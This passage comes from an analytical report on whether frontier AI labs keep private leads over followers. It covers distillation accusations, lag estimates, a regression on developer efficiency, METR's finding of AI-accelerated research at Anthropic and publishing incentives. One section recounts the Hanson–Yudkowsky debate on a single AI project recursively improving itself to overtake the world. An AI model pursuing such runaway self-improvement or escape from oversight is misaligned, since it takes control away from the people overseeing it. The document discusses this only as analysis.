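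The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its R1 model. Epoch AI compares the results on the AIME and MATH competition problems and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
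| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its science knowledge as measured by GPQA, where guessing alone scores 25%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. It guesses that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of abilities. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which outperformed open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of that recipe, so its share of the saving is at most a factor of six.

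Epoch AI and DeepSeek give different accounts of how the Qwen models learned from R1. Epoch AI writes that they learned from R1's full probabilities for each token, which a company can get only if it has the weights. DeepSeek's report describes ordinary fine-tuning on written examples. The difference matters because customers of a closed model receive only written answers, which were evidently enough to train the Qwen models.

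Distillation can bring a follower close to a leader but is unlikely to take it past one, and the leader can withhold its best model. Followers also need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning, because a model learns some skills only from its own trial and error.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs systematically. Just Security recounts that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, according to PC Gamer, the White House described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities mainly in China, and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

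According to CyberScoop, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote in September that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). A later report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China also attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

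China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "groundless" and credited the country's self-reliance. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, also quotes an analyst, Brendan Burke, who instead argues that export controls left Chinese companies short of computing power, so they had to find ways to compute attention that needed less of it.

Both explanations can be true. A model's answers don't reveal how it stores its cache or what number format its developer used in training, so DeepSeek can't have obtained latent attention or its 8-bit training recipe by distillation. But it could have used another model's answers to teach skills to a model built with those methods.

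The alleged volume fits this division. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure Epoch AI uses for MiniMax, 16 million exchanges come to 160 billion tokens. That is 1% of the text Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2, but 40 times as much as DeepSeek used to distill R1. Distillation on this scale couldn't replace pretraining, but it could make a large difference afterwards, though the number of exchanges doesn't show how large.

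The agencies also claimed that distillation let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it reported as $5.6 million. But better training data would improve the model without changing the number of chip-hours, so the figure could be accurate and still leave out work that OpenAI had paid for.

If followers depend mainly on distillation, they should be weakest where leaders refuse to answer or don't sell access. Kimi K3 fits that prediction. British and American government testers found it far behind the best American models at exploiting security flaws, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. But according to the House report, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release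 five months earlier. Zhipu couldn't buy access to Mythos Preview, so it would have had trouble distilling it.

### How far behind are the followers?

Several organisations have measured how many months the followers are behind the leaders. They include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, and Britain's AI Security Institute (results reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Their estimates differ by a factor of two or more.

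| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | May 2026 | About 8 months |
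| Clark | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | First half of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates the scores many times from resampled test results. It counts the open model as having caught up if that model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous standard. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the average lag in 2026 grows from four months to six.

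The gap in scores also points to a longer lag. Open models were on average 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI finds the best score has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months.

CAISI's estimate may be longer because of the tests it chose. Two of its nine benchmarks used questions that developers couldn't have trained on, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests. Like Raschka's figures, both estimates leave out whatever the leaders keep in-house.

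The lag also depends on the date, so an average over many months is more informative than the lag on any one day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released. It was still the best open model 29 days later, on December 3, so its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was then 177 days behind.

The open models' lag has been fairly steady, at three to four months by Epoch AI's usual method. This is good evidence that the leaders haven't been pulling further ahead of the followers with the models they release. But if models start improving faster, the gap in ability can grow even while the lag in months stays the same. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a four-month lag was a gap of 2 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag is a gap of almost 5 points.

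The lag is also shorter than the leaders' spending on compute would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If algorithms also become four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed, effective compute at the frontier grows about 16-fold a year. A four-month lag then corresponds to a 2.5x lead in effective compute, and an eight-month lag to a little over 6x. Both leads are smaller than the tenfold difference in compute, even before counting any private methods.

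Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took eleven times as much training compute as K2.5, but calls the estimate speculative. At a rate of fourfold a year, ordinary progress in algorithms would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about two over those months. The remaining factor of about six could come from distillation, Moonshot's own methods, tests that overstate open models' abilities, or an error in the GPT-5 estimate.

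We can't distinguish these causes from the lag alone. It could stay at four months because everyone shares the same methods and the compute gap is constant, or because the leaders' private methods are improving while followers distill more. If the leaders blocked distillation and the lag didn't grow, that would be strong evidence that followers had been staying close to the leaders through their own research and shared methods.

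## How large is the leaders' private advantage, and could it grow?

Mertens and colleagues tried to measure directly how much of the leaders' advantage comes from private methods, which the lag between leaders and followers can't show. They gathered the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, then estimated how much better each developer's models scored than their compute and release date would predict.

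### The regression

Their main measure is accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing. They converted each model's accuracy y to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), so that a score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

A tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the log-odds by 0.789. Models released in the same period share a period effect, which represents progress across the whole field. Models from the same company share a developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the paper's title. The model effect accounts for what compute, period and developer don't explain.

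To turn an effect into a compute multiplier, they worked out how much extra compute would raise the score by the same amount:

multiplier = 10^(effect / 0.789)

The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.692 higher than for the year to September 2023. That gives a shared gain of 7.5x, or roughly 3.5x a year, close to Amodei's guess of fourfold. The developer effects, measured against small developers, range from 2.3x for DeepSeek to 60.5x for Microsoft and slightly more for Nvidia.

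The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. That is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, which Mertens and colleagues break down as follows (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times as much compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the whole field | +0.7 |
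| OpenAI's developer effect compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
| GPT-4.5's model effect compared with Llama 2's | −1.3 |

Compute accounts for more than the entire rise. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead for long without more of it than its rivals.

Private methods matter more for small, low-compute models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, with developer effects and shared progress contributing about equally. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, developer effects explain 14%, and model-specific effects account for nearly half. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

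The 80% to 90% figure applies to the rise in the best score while compute grew 5,000-fold. Two rivals at the same date differ in compute by a factor of perhaps ten, so private methods could matter much more to the difference between them.

### How reliable are the estimates?

The developer effects are very uncertain for the companies that matter most here. The table shows each effect as a multiplier, with a rough 95% range calculated from the study's standard errors.

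| Developer | Multiplier over small developers | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62x | 41x to 92x |
| Microsoft | 60.5x | 37x to 99x |
| 01.AI | 23x | 9x to 57x |
| xAI | 13x | 0.2x to 950x |
| OpenAI | 10x | 0.2x to 550x |
| Anthropic | 9x | 0.2x to 380x |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7x | 2x to 22x |
| Google | 6x | 2x to 19x |
| Meta | 5x | 1x to 23x |
| DeepSeek | 2.3x | 0.6x to 8x |

On the central estimates, OpenAI is between four and five times as efficient as DeepSeek. But the ranges are so wide that OpenAI could be far ahead or well behind.

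DeepSeek's figure is also too low, apparently because of a mistake. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3's training compute as 10^25.8 operations. The rule of thumb gives that number when applied to all 671 billion of the model's parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones. The true compute is 18 times lower, so the regression treats the saving from a mixture of experts, a published method, as extra compute.

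The error affects the main conclusion too. The training compute of closed models is secret, so Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, then repeated the analysis without those models to check that the result didn't depend on them. In that version V3 is the top model, and its extra compute appears to explain about 80% of its improvement over Llama 2 70B. With the correct figure, V3 used only four times as much compute as Llama 2, which would explain about a quarter of the improvement. The rest would have to come from better methods and data.

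The estimate of GPT-4.5's compute may be too high as well. GPT-4.5 scored about 0.5 lower in log-odds than the study's coefficients predict, as if OpenAI had used only a quarter of the estimated compute. The estimate may be wrong, or the model may have been inefficient. If OpenAI did use a quarter as much, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.4. Compute would still be by far the largest factor, but it would no longer quite explain the whole rise.

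The shared gain of 7.5x isn't stable either. When Mertens and colleagues include only the 122 models from major developers, their coefficients imply a gain of 2.2x, which isn't statistically different from no gain. For the larger half of those models, the coefficients imply 51x. In that half, DeepSeek appears about 160,000 times as efficient as Nvidia, the most efficient developer in the full sample. That can't be right, and it shows that the smaller samples can't support strong conclusions. Even the full sample contains less information than its size suggests, because 770 of the models are built on 211 base models.

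"Secret sauce" is also a misleading name for the developer effects, which Mertens and colleagues acknowledge include good data and teacher models. Microsoft's best-known models of the period were the small Phi models, which it trained partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining the remainder to imitate the original. The study lists Minitron's training compute as 10^21.4 operations, enough for a model that size to process about 100 billion tokens, so the figure evidently excludes the larger model's training. Much of the apparent efficiency at the top of the table therefore comes from compute used to train other models. Both companies also described these techniques in published papers, so the techniques were not secret.

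The choice of test matters less. When Mertens and colleagues used difficult mathematics problems instead of MMLU-Pro, the shared gain rose from 7.5x to 11x, and compute was still the largest factor at the frontier. A more serious limit is that the study leaves out reasoning models such as o1 and stops in March 2025. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of how leaders improve their models. Mertens and colleagues report that when they add ten reasoning models, progress at the frontier depends less on compute.

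The period effects can't show who made the shared gains. If DeepSeek publishes a method and OpenAI adopts it, the gain appears in the period effect. The same happens if OpenAI's idea leaks to DeepSeek, or if all the large labs find similar methods separately and keep them secret. Because each company's developer effect is fixed for the two and a half years, the regression also can't show whether any private lead was growing.

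The study shows that compute is very important and that developers differ in efficiency, but it doesn't give a usable number for the private advantage of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### What the leaders keep secret

Outsiders have to estimate the leaders' private advantage because the companies disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added criteria and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

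Rankings among the six companies scored in all three years avoid part of this problem. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, OpenAI and Meta dropped from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while Anthropic rose to second. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was so late with its Gemini 2.5 report that British lawmakers questioned the delay, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

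Anthropic's high rank in the index doesn't mean that it publishes its training methods. The index covers 15 areas, including access to models and monitoring after release, and a company can do well in many of them without explaining how it trains a model. A rival's engineers would learn more from DeepSeek's V3 report than from the disclosures that earn a perfect score in several of those areas.

Google's researchers published much of what the followers built on. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" research into generative AI. If methods improve fourfold a year, delaying all its papers by six months would give Google a lasting private lead of about 2x over companies that relied on them, even if it eventually published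 everything. Some papers may never come out, which would make the lead larger.

Secrecy is only indirect evidence of an advantage, since a company can also hide methods that its rivals already have.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Private leads could grow faster if AI systems do much of the research. A company with a better model could use it to find better training methods, then use those methods to train an even better one. Rivals without access to the model would not get the same help.

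METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence that such a process has started. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

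METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

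The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic may have scored its earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR couldn't determine which explanation is right, and the answer matters a great deal for estimating private leads.

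*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

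The acceleration is much clearer in Anthropic's internal models than in the ones it sells. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue there was one jump, with the Mythos model, and otherwise no change in pace. Estimates based on what followers can see may therefore understate the leader's progress.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redaction is the most direct public sign that a leader believes it has a private advantage worth protecting, but it doesn't show that the advantage lies in training methods. The material METR examined included compute budgets, benchmark scores and forecasts, any of which could help a rival decide where to invest. Anthropic may also have redacted, out of caution, information that its closest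 rivals already had.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one of Anthropic's models can meet it by replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company can meet it by doubling its pace of progress, so that it makes as much progress in one year as it would in two at the baseline rate. For the doubling to count, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy applies as soon as Anthropic expects the doubling, even if it hasn't yet shown up in the company's data.

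On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold on its own, though the company was uncertain about that.

In August, Anthropic's risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

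The November statement appeared in a share prospectus, and investors may like a company whose research is speeding up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads an earlier version of the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of its research. But a company can be held legally liable for false statements in its prospectus, and METR's independent estimate points in the same direction. The larger problem is that Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts behind its decision, so outsiders can't check how much acceleration it expects or when.

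Neither METR's finding nor the threshold indicates how much of the progress stays private. Leakage has a large effect, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose methods normally improve fourfold a year for everyone, and AI doubles one leader's pace, so its methods improve 16-fold a year, an extra factor of four. The table shows how much this adds to its lead over a follower that continues at the normal pace.

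| What happens to the extra gains | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None leak | 4x | 16x | 64x |
| A factor of 2 leaks each year | 2x | 4x | 8x |
| All leak after six months | 2x | 2x | 2x |

If every method leaks eventually, the extra lead stops growing once the leader's research settles at its new steady pace, however fast that is. The lead keeps compounding if some methods never leak. These numbers are only an illustration, because METR measured the overall improvement in models, not in methods.

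### Would leaders keep their best research models to themselves?

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, conducted in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Researchers were more divided on whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep them internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

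The most common reason for keeping a model internal, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing it would help competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned scarce computing power, because chips that serve customers can't also run experiments. One of them suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Six mentioned security and the spread of capabilities. One expected companies to train a very strong model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

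The main reason for release was money, which also came up in ten interviews. Companies need revenue to justify the next round of investment, and a startup founder argued that researchers overestimate the chance of secrecy because they overlook this need. Seven interviewees thought governments might intervene to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves.

The group is small and probably not representative. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and Field and colleagues recruited several of them by searching for papers on self-improving AI. The reasons are still informative, though the percentages aren't. Later events support both sides. Anthropic has kept selling models that help with AI research. But on November 30, 2026, it postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for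 latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei said he might extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

The delay is meant to improve safety, but it could also add to Anthropic's private lead. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in general release. If Anthropic's own researchers use the new model in the meantime, they get help that rivals can't buy. Followers also can't distill the model until they can query it. At the ordinary fourfold rate, six weeks amounts to a factor of 1.2.

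### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The question of whether one AI project could pull away from the rest long predates today's models. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single project might improve its AI so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world combined.

Yudkowsky thought this was likely. People had improved their tools while their brains stayed much the same, but an AI that could redesign itself would improve its own ability to design, so each improvement would make the next easier to find. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where a small change determines whether a reaction dies out or grows on its own. He also thought intelligence might depend on a few deep insights, so the first project to find them could gain a great deal at once. And he doubted that AIs with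 different designs could easily exchange what they had learned, so improvements would mostly accumulate inside the project that made them.

Hanson expected AI to develop more like the rest of the economy, where most progress comes from many small innovations by many organisations, which buy, copy and adapt each other's work. A project that tried to develop everything by itself would miss most of these innovations. He also argued that advantages had leaked to others more over the course of history. Early humans couldn't pass their advantages to other species, for instance, while industrial methods spread from country to country through trade and imitation.

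One of Hanson's thought experiments is close to the present situation. A company that makes tools for making better tools stops selling them and uses them only to improve its own work, until it can outcompete everyone else. Hanson thought investors should be sceptical of such a plan. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and his laboratory didn't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools hadn't changed the brains of the people using them, so the feedback loop was too weak.

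If METR's estimate is right, AI already contributes substantially to improving AI. Yudkowsky's argument requires this, and Engelbart's experience might have led people to doubt it. But a doubling of pace over about a year, at a company with thousands of staff and an enormous computing budget, is far slower than the takeoff Yudkowsky described. It also doesn't show whether the loop would keep going without more people and chips.

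The evidence on borrowing supports Hanson. Yudkowsky expected different designs to prevent exchange, and so far he has been mostly wrong. Latent attention, small experts and Muon spread to companies in several countries within months or a couple of years. They needed some adaptation. Zhipu, for example, found that Muon worked badly with latent attention. But most developers use similar enough transformers for one lab's method to work in another's model.

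Most published improvements are modest, as Hanson expected, but the transformer and reasoning models were big steps. Neither remained exclusive to the company that developed it, even though OpenAI had disclosed little about its reasoning model, o1.

These cases come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so they are weaker evidence about a company whose AI systems find, test and apply new methods with little human involvement.

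### Would AI-run research still leak?

People carry ideas between companies when they change jobs, talk to friends or publish papers. An AI system that works inside one company does none of these things unless its developer allows it. If AI does more of the research, fewer employees may need to understand any particular method, and a company could more strictly limit what each of them knows. According to Zinner, Anthropic's safety policy includes a plan to record critical development activity and have AI watch for insider threats. The plan is meant to prevent theft and dangerous behaviour, but it would also make trade secrets harder to leak.

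Followers would still learn from leaders in other ways. Leaders need revenue, so they sell strong models, and followers can use those models in their research or learn from their outputs. Interviewees told Field and colleagues that insiders might leak important results and that AI companies like to boast about what they can do. A boast is enough to show followers that something works. Mathematicians and engineers at different companies also often find the same method independently, and AI might make that more common if several companies give similar systems the same problem.

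Followers will have AI researchers too. If their best models are four to eight months behind, they can get roughly the research help that the leaders had four to eight months earlier. AI would then speed up both groups, starting later for the followers. The gap in ability would still widen while progress was accelerating, but the lag in months wouldn't grow.

That argument assumes that followers have enough chips to use their AI researchers. An AI system that does research needs compute both to run and to do experiments. A leader with ten times as many chips could run about ten times as many AI researchers of the same quality, so its advantage in compute would also help it find more new methods. Publishing could still spread those methods, but the leaders would find more of them first.

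## Will follower labs keep publishing?

The leaders can learn from followers' research only as long as followers publish it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta choose to publish research they paid for, which their rivals can read for free. How long they continue depends on what they gain from it and, since October 2026, on what the Chinese and American governments do.

### The economics of giving research away

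Robert Allen's *Collective Invention* (1983) describes ironmakers in Cleveland, in the north-east of England, who told each other how their new blast furnaces performed. A furnace was too expensive to build just as an experiment, so each firm learned mostly from what the others had built. Between the 1850s and the 1870s, furnaces grew from about 50 feet tall to 80 feet or more, the temperature of the air blown into them rose from 600°F to 1,400°F, and they burned less fuel per ton of iron. Allen offered three explanations for the openness: engineers wanted to build their reputations, secrets were hard to keep when many people knew them, and some firms owned local ore mines, which gained value as smelting improved.

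Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, in *Profiting from Voluntary Information Spillovers* (2003), studied firms that improve a technology they use and then tell others how. IBM, for example, gave equipment makers and even rival chipmakers details of its process for copper wiring on chips, which helped suppliers build better equipment for it. In simplified form, a firm gains from revealing a method if

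benefit that comes back to the firm > c × rivals' gain

where c is the share of the rivals' gain that comes at the firm's expense. Suppose a method saves three rivals $10 million each, and publishing it brings the firm $5 million through better tools and easier hiring. If the firms mostly serve different markets and c is 0.1, publishing costs $3 million and is worthwhile. If they compete for the same customers and c is 0.5, it costs $15 million and the firm should keep quiet.

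A firm can also publish only part of what it knows. Henkel (2006) surveyed companies that adapt the Linux operating system for use in devices and found that they released about half of the code they wrote. DeepSeek does this too, describing its architecture in detail in its reports but disclosing little about its training data. In a leaked talk to investors, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng called data almost half of the model and said that half of the company's core researchers were labelling it (translated in Wu, 2026, *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*).

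### What the developers get from it

In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue, the way it would a closed developer's, because Meta didn't sell access to models. He wanted Llama to become a standard that outsiders would improve, and he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system the way its phone apps depend on Apple's rules. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its server designs, which suppliers then adopted. In the formula, Meta's c was close to zero. But c rises as soon as Meta charges for its models, and outside improvements are worth little to Meta if most developers build on another company's model.

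In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, Liang was asked whether rivals would copy multi-head latent attention. He replied that a closed developer's advantage is only temporary and that DeepSeek's real protection was its team's know-how. He thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that researchers find it rewarding when others follow their work. The V2 paper did win admirers in Silicon Valley. Andrew Carr, who had worked at OpenAI, applied its training setup to his own models.

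Recruiting is a reason to publish papers, since readers can learn little from weights alone about who had the idea. But richer companies can also use papers to decide whom to hire. If DeepSeek's best people left for higher pay, publishing would have helped rivals take the know-how that Liang relies on.

Liang also thought at the time that DeepSeek was far behind. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker architectures and training methods, and that weaker data doubled the requirement again. A company that far behind has few secrets a leader would want. By July 2026 he was telling investors that the main gap was in computing power rather than know-how, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. If he is right, DeepSeek's papers are now more useful to the leaders than they were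 when he said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing.

Publishing can also push down rivals' prices. V2 cost about one yuan per million tokens to run, a seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo, and it set off a price war among Chinese developers. Liang said the price war was an accident. Publishing to lower prices works best for a company that earns its money elsewhere. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when cheap models from any developer get more people to use AI. That gives it a reason to publish as long as open models mostly run on its hardware.

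DeepSeek has no such business. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* explains that it earns most of its revenue from companies that pay to use its models over the internet. It earns nothing from companies that run the models themselves, because its licence lets them do so for free. Liang told investors that this doesn't hurt revenue, since running a large model cheaply is very hard even for someone who has all the details. DeepSeek's figures from February 2025 put R1's daily revenue at $562,027 and its profit at 545% of cost, or about 85% of revenue. These figures are theoretical because they count free use at full price, but they suggest DeepSeek could compete on cost with anyone who hosted its model.

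State policy also gives Chinese developers a reason to publish. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China write in a joint report that China's State Council has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Xi Jinping repeated the commitment to open-source AI at the World AI Conference. In DigiChina's *Forum*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer found this notable because of speculation that rising training costs would soon force Chinese companies to close their models. Official support can encourage a company to publish, but it doesn't pay for the next training run, and Beijing can withdraw it. Beijing has reportedly already considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to the House report.

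### What they have done

A developer can stop releasing weights and still explain its methods, as Google did when it published its early work on mixtures of experts. It can also release weights without explaining its methods. A startup that wants a cheap model to adapt needs the weights, but an engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI already has a better model and would learn more from a report on the methods.

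Meta published both weights and a technical report for Llama 3, but only weights for Llama 4. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). Meta then prioritized models it could keep proprietary and charge for, according to Jewish World Review. Safety may have been a real concern, but Meta also had more to lose from releasing its models once it planned to charge for them.

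In August 2026, Meta partly reversed course. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough for a laptop, which Meta trained by distillation from its proprietary Muse Spark. Meta also announced that it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta also had a political reason, since flexible American rules for open models would give it an advantage over both companies (Citizen Digital, *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*). Meta can pursue these aims by releasing weights, without publishing another report like Llama 3's. It withheld some of the ingredients used to make Glimmer.

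Alibaba kept its largest Qwen models, such as Qwen3-Max, as a paid service into 2026 while releasing smaller ones, but there is now an open version of Qwen3.8-Max, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (roughly, "No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"). Zhipu has sold access to some models before releasing their weights. A short delay like this protects early sales but hardly affects the leaders, who need months to use a new method.

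Baidu moved in the opposite direction. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that open models would fall behind closed ones, but in June 2025 the company released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models. It has since kept the larger ERNIE 5.0 closed. Alibaba and Baidu both seem to decide model by model, so whether a flagship is open or closed is not a reliable sign of what they will do next.

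DeepSeek has published the most consistently. It has described its methods from V2 through V4 and V4.1-Flash, and has released all its models since R1 under the permissive MIT licence. In the 2026 talk, Liang told investors that he saw no necessary benefit in closed models and that DeepSeek was glad to help even competitors such as Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. The investors would presumably have preferred to hear that DeepSeek had something exclusive to sell. The transcript is unofficial, but the state-owned outlet Yicai also reported that he expected to keep the most advanced models open.

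In October 2026, DeepSeek went further and released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its own models. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think it is probably far more efficient than existing open tools, and cite estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of up to 90% with it. They call this the first time a leading lab has shared such software. Liang had argued that open weights were harmless to DeepSeek because others couldn't run them as cheaply, and DeepInfer gives away part of that advantage. The release is better evidence of DeepSeek's commitment than anything Liang said, because a company that cared only about revenue would probably have kept the software private.

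That commitment may depend heavily on Liang. DeepSeek accepted outside money for the first time in 2026, at a valuation of about $52 billion, and was considering a stock market listing. ChinaTalk writes that Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a further funding round and postponed the listing again. Shareholders with more influence might ask why DeepSeek gives away its most profitable software.

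If DeepSeek stopped publishing, the leaders could still read other labs' reports. Brand and Lambert's October selection includes a model from Xiaomi, which published a detailed report and some of its reinforcement learning environments. It also includes a new Nemotron model, which Nvidia released with a detailed report and most of the training data.

### China's draft export controls

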